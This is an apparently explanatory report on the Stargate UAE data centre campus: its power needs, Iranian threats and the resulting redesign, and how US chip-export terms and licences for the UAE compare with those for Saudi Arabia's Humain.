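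The wider campus might have other large American tenants besides OpenAI. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with companies including Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

### Electricity for the site

The partners plan to power the campus with nuclear, solar and natural gas, but their announcement does not give the share of each. The shares matter because an AI data centre runs day and night. Solar panels can supply it cheaply at noon, but after dark the electricity has to come from reactors, gas turbines or storage. In August the cluster would also need electricity when the country's air conditioning is using a lot of it.

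The press release in IT Business Net calculates how much electricity each stage could use, assuming that cooling and other overheads add 18 percent to the computers' power use and that the computers run at full load all year. The release seems to come from a company with an interest in the market, but its arithmetic is sound.

| Stage | Computers alone | Whole site | Electricity per year | Share of UAE demand in 2025 |
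|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | 236 megawatts | 2.1 terawatt-hours | 1.2% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 1.18 gigawatts | 10.3 terawatt-hours | 6.0% |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 5.9 gigawatts | 51.7 terawatt-hours | 29.9% |

These are upper limits, since no cluster runs at full power all year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the whole campus's share slightly lower, at a quarter of current demand. That is about what 5 gigawatts would use without the overheads.

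The grid should be able to handle the first two buildings, although they could use two thirds as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres did in 2025. The full gigawatt is harder to fit into existing plans. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast in March 2026 that all the country's data centres together would use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use more than that if it ran above about 60 percent of full load. Wood Mackenzie either left most of the cluster out of its forecast or doubts that it will be running by then. According to the press release, the forecast covers ordinary rented server space, which supports the first explanation.

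### Iranian attacks and threats

The United States and Israel began their air war on Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon was still reporting disrupted cloud services in the region in September, according to The Straits Times. Satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had aimed missiles at both, الاقتصادية reported, so Iran had probably hit at least one more site after March.

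In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war. A missile meant for the base could therefore endanger the data centre.

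Reuters said the location had not been publicly known before then. Secrecy was unlikely to protect the site for long, because a construction project of this size is visible in satellite images, which Epoch AI uses to track it.

No report has described a strike on Stargate UAE itself. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that work on the campus continued throughout the war, with measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand or confidence, though as the developer it has an interest in saying so. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, was less sure. He expected the largest cloud companies to spread their data centres across more regions as a hedge, and warned that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech property with no servers inside.

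### The redesign of the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Four of the six people who told Reuters about the revision in September 2026 said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The six, who all spoke anonymously, included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions.

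To protect the facilities, officials are considering putting some underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains, according to the report in The Straits Times. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountain ranges. Three sources said the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

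Two of the people said the first phase would go ahead at the existing site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. That makes sense, because the foundations and two halls were already there. Stargate UAE would then stay near the air base, while most of the planned 5 gigawatts of capacity would be built elsewhere.

Dispersal would make it much harder for one attack to disable the whole system. But each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and guards, and American inspectors would have to check chips in many places instead of one. Separate data centres can easily share the work of answering users' questions, which the partners gave as one purpose of Stargate UAE. Training a single large model is harder to divide, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

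G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards, which neither confirms nor rules out the redesign. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" but did not comment on the site's layout. SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect cost and schedule.

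## Saudi and Emirati terms and chip volumes compared

The May 2025 terms for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh differed on nearly every point.

| | Abu Dhabi | Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement | Government agreement, with one campus as its first project | Separate company deals |
| Builder | G42 | Humain, for most of the capacity |
| Operator | American companies, perhaps with G42 | Apparently Humain |
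| Who gets the chips | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers; in the reported draft, one fifth to G42 | Humain; up to 5,000 for the Saudi Data & AI Authority |
| Security conditions | Customer checks and closer alignment with US rules, without details | None published |
| Investment owed in the US | Data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | General $600 billion pledge, no matching duty |
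| Announced power | 5 gigawatts, including a first phase of 1 gigawatt | Up to 500 megawatts with Nvidia, plus part of AMD's 500 |
| Chips | None published; 500,000 a year in the reported draft | 18,000 GB300s first, several hundred thousand over five years |

Under the US Department of Commerce's framework for the UAE, Washington had to set conditions for only one site and one builder, and it intended most of the chips for American companies that it already regulates. In Riyadh, companies such as Humain and NVIDIA made the deals themselves, and neither the US nor the Saudi government published rules for guarding the chips. BIS would have to set any security terms licence by licence.

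Saudi Arabia got its own government agreement, the Strategic AI Partnership, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls it a memorandum of understanding and says in one sentence that it gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". That sentence does not mention customer checks, chip numbers or a matching clause. Saudi Arabia also raised its general investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, but the White House did not reserve any of the increase for data centres.

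### Chips and megawatts on one scale

The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in a January 2026 memo that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips, which matches the figure of 2 kilowatts per GB300.

| Item | Arithmetic | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's first phase | 18,000 chips × 2 kW | 36 megawatts |
| Largest single-company approval of November 2025 | 35,000 chips × 2 kW | 70 megawatts |
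| First two halls of Stargate UAE | 200,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | 100,000 chips |
| Humain's May 2025 plan with Nvidia | 500,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | 250,000 chips |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | 500,000 chips |
| Humain's November 2025 plan | 600,000 chips × 2 kW | 1.2 gigawatts |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | 2.5 million chips |

If the Emirati figures cover only the computers' power, not cooling, about 18 percent more chips would fit. Either way, the campus was about ten times the size of Humain's original Nvidia plan.

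Bloomberg described G42's share of the reported quota both as 100,000 chips a year for three years and as the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. The figures agree only if each of the 300,000 chips counts as 3.3 to 5 H100s. That range is plausible for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the sources were probably describing the same quota. Reading the H100 figure as a number of new chips would overstate G42's share by a factor of about three to five.

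By the same conversion range, Humain's first 18,000 GB300s equal 60,000 to 90,000 H100s. That order alone would have exceeded the basic allowance of 50,000 H100s that the AI diffusion rule set for all of Saudi Arabia.

### The first licences

Microsoft received licences for the UAE in September 2025 and said it was the first company to get them from the Trump administration that year. They cover GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s, a much older Nvidia chip. An A100 scores roughly a third as high as an H100 on the BIS performance scale, so the licences cover the equivalent of roughly 19,000 H100s, or 4,000 to 6,000 GB300s. The GB300s would draw around 10 megawatts. Microsoft had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under earlier licences.

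In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle. Its anonymous sources called these the first licences under the May agreement. These licences may overlap with Microsoft's. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first two halls of Stargate UAE comes to about $76,000 a chip, including buildings. At that price, $3 billion would pay for about 40,000 chips, or more if the licences cover only hardware.

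The Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to wait until 19 November for the U.S. Department of Commerce to authorise their chip purchases. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute urged it to publish them and set a delivery timetable, since AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives.

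The equal allocations met more of Humain's near-term needs than G42's. Humain could buy nearly twice the chips it needed for its first phase. G42 could buy about a third of what the reported quota would have given it in one year, enough for only 70 of the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE. But Microsoft, Oracle and others also held licences for the UAE, and no comparable set for American companies in Saudi Arabia is public. So although the two state-backed companies had equal allocations in November 2025, the UAE as a country was probably already ahead.

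### The July 2026 rule

The UAE moved much further ahead on 10 July 2026, when BIS changed the country's export status. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), puts it in A:5, a group of close American partners. The UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export-control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

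Membership alone does not let an Emirati company buy AI chips freely. The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026) that BIS kept the licence requirement for the country and exempted particular buyers.

| Buyer | Access to AI chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
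| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS set no limit on how many chips they can buy, so the rule is less restrictive for them than the reported quota.

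The exempt American companies closely match the campus's potential tenants. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (September 2025) reported that Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing space there, though none had signed. All five are exempt, as are OpenAI and Oracle, the operators of Stargate UAE.

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, which considers American security interests and the applicant's record of compliance. The Commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Pentagon, where some officials had doubted that G42 had broken with China, has no named role.

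BIS justified the upgrade mainly on military and commercial grounds. It cited the September 2024 defence partnership, the war with Iran, the UAE's export-control system and the country's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. It also valued Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which presumably includes pledges.

### G42's April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption after 6 April 2027 and have to apply like anyone else, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or BIS extends the date. The rule does not define a US company. The American firms on the list qualify because they are headquartered in the United States, not because they have American shareholders.

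In September 2026, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources in reporting that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 was also considering setting up a new company in the United States. It had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* says Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that G42 might raise billions of dollars from outside investors, so G42 may be considering the sale partly to raise money.

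The published deadline makes the reported motive credible. But BIS could also keep G42 on the list as an Emirati company, so TNW overstates the case when it calls American ownership the only structure that needs no renewal. The campus could still receive new chips after a missed deadline, because OpenAI, Oracle and the other American companies would keep their exemptions. The effect on Stargate UAE would depend on whether G42 or its American partners import the chips.

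The November 2026 rule on remote access limits how much computing power any of these buyers can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies once a data centre supplies them with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H100s or some 150 to 230 GB300s. The July exemptions do not override end-use controls like this one, so G42 would need permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company. BIS also counts linked data centres together, so the rule would cover a UAE campus split into several sites.

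### Saudi Arabia since November 2025

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule. It is outside the A:5 group, and its buyers still need licences for advanced AI chips. Commerce appears not to have announced a larger Saudi authorisation since it approved 35,000 chips in November 2025. It does not normally publish individual licences, so it may have granted others.

Humain's plans grew much faster than its export permissions. The 35,000 chips would cover about 6 percent of the 600,000 in the three-year plan it announced the day they were authorised. Chips for the plan's American sites need no export licence, but Humain did not say how it would divide the total between the United States and Saudi Arabia.

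HUMAIN found a large American customer in Elon Musk's xAI, which a HUMAIN release names as its partner for the first 18,000 GB300s and for a Saudi data centre of more than 500 megawatts. The chips would therefore help train xAI's Grok models, although they had looked like a purchase for Saudi Arabia's own AI company.

The next sizeable Nvidia order, in October 2026, was modest. Humain planned about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts. The plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, about 50% more than a GB300 needs, which suggests newer chips or room to expand.

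If the 27,000 chips are additional to the first 18,000, Humain had specific plans for 45,000 chips after one year of its three-year programme, or 7.5 percent of 600,000. This exceeds the 35,000 that Commerce authorised, so Humain would need another approval unless the American customer obtains its own licence.

Money may be as much of a constraint as permission. Buying 600,000 chips and constructing the buildings to house them would cost about $46 billion, based on the $76,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Humain was looking for outside capital in September 2026, and an analyst suggested to AGBI that a stock-market listing could help it diversify its funding.

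Humain has also ordered from other chipmakers. Qualcomm's share, unspecified in May 2025, was later set at 200 megawatts starting in 2026, and Humain added a partnership with the chip startup Groq, according to Fortune (2025). The AMD venture has doubled its target to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* reports that the venture's next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, is due to begin in 2027. These deals make Humain less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on Washington, because advanced AI chips from other American companies also need licences.

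Humain aims to reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *The Landlord Question* by Marks, an analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute. The 2034 target would exceed the capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Marks doubts that Humain will find enough customers for that much capacity, because the leading American AI laboratories have committed most of their training work through 2027 to suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

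### Why the UAE got more

Military partnership, the official explanation, fits the timing best. The UAE was already a Major Defense Partner in November 2025, when Washington gave G42 and Humain the same number of chips. The war with Iran began three months later, and the upgrade followed in July. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting started. But wartime support cannot be the whole reason. Israel fought alongside the United States and is not in the A:5 group, and Saudi Arabia had signed a strategic defence agreement with Washington in November.

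G42 could also point to more security measures than Humain. It had removed its Huawei equipment before Humain existed, and it announced its monitoring system in February 2026, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China, and its oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek, as Fortune noted. Humain says it will not build on Chinese technology, but Marks points out that this promise does not stop it from renting American chips to Chinese customers.

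The difference in trust is smaller than that comparison suggests. American officials worry about G42's history, and BIS granted the company an exemption lasting less than nine months. Washington seems to trust the American companies in the UAE much more than it trusts G42.

Investment probably helped the UAE, but the totals do not explain much by themselves, since its $1.4 trillion pledge is less than one and a half times Saudi Arabia's. The matching clause, which Saudi Arabia does not have, probably helped more. In July BIS wrote that access for the UAE would not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

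Critics cite another reason, the business dealings between Sheikh Tahnoon's companies and the Trump family. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress that this theory wrongly assumed the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology, TNW reported. His argument is more convincing for the 2025 approvals, which Saudi Arabia also received, than for the July rule.

The most practical explanation is that the UAE reserved most of its campus for American companies from the start. BIS could then exempt eight firms under its own jurisdiction and put a time limit on the Emirati firms. Humain began as the main user of its own chips, so Washington had fewer American companies to exempt. Humain has since moved towards the Emirati model, with xAI as a partner and about 60 percent of its October expansion set aside for an American customer.
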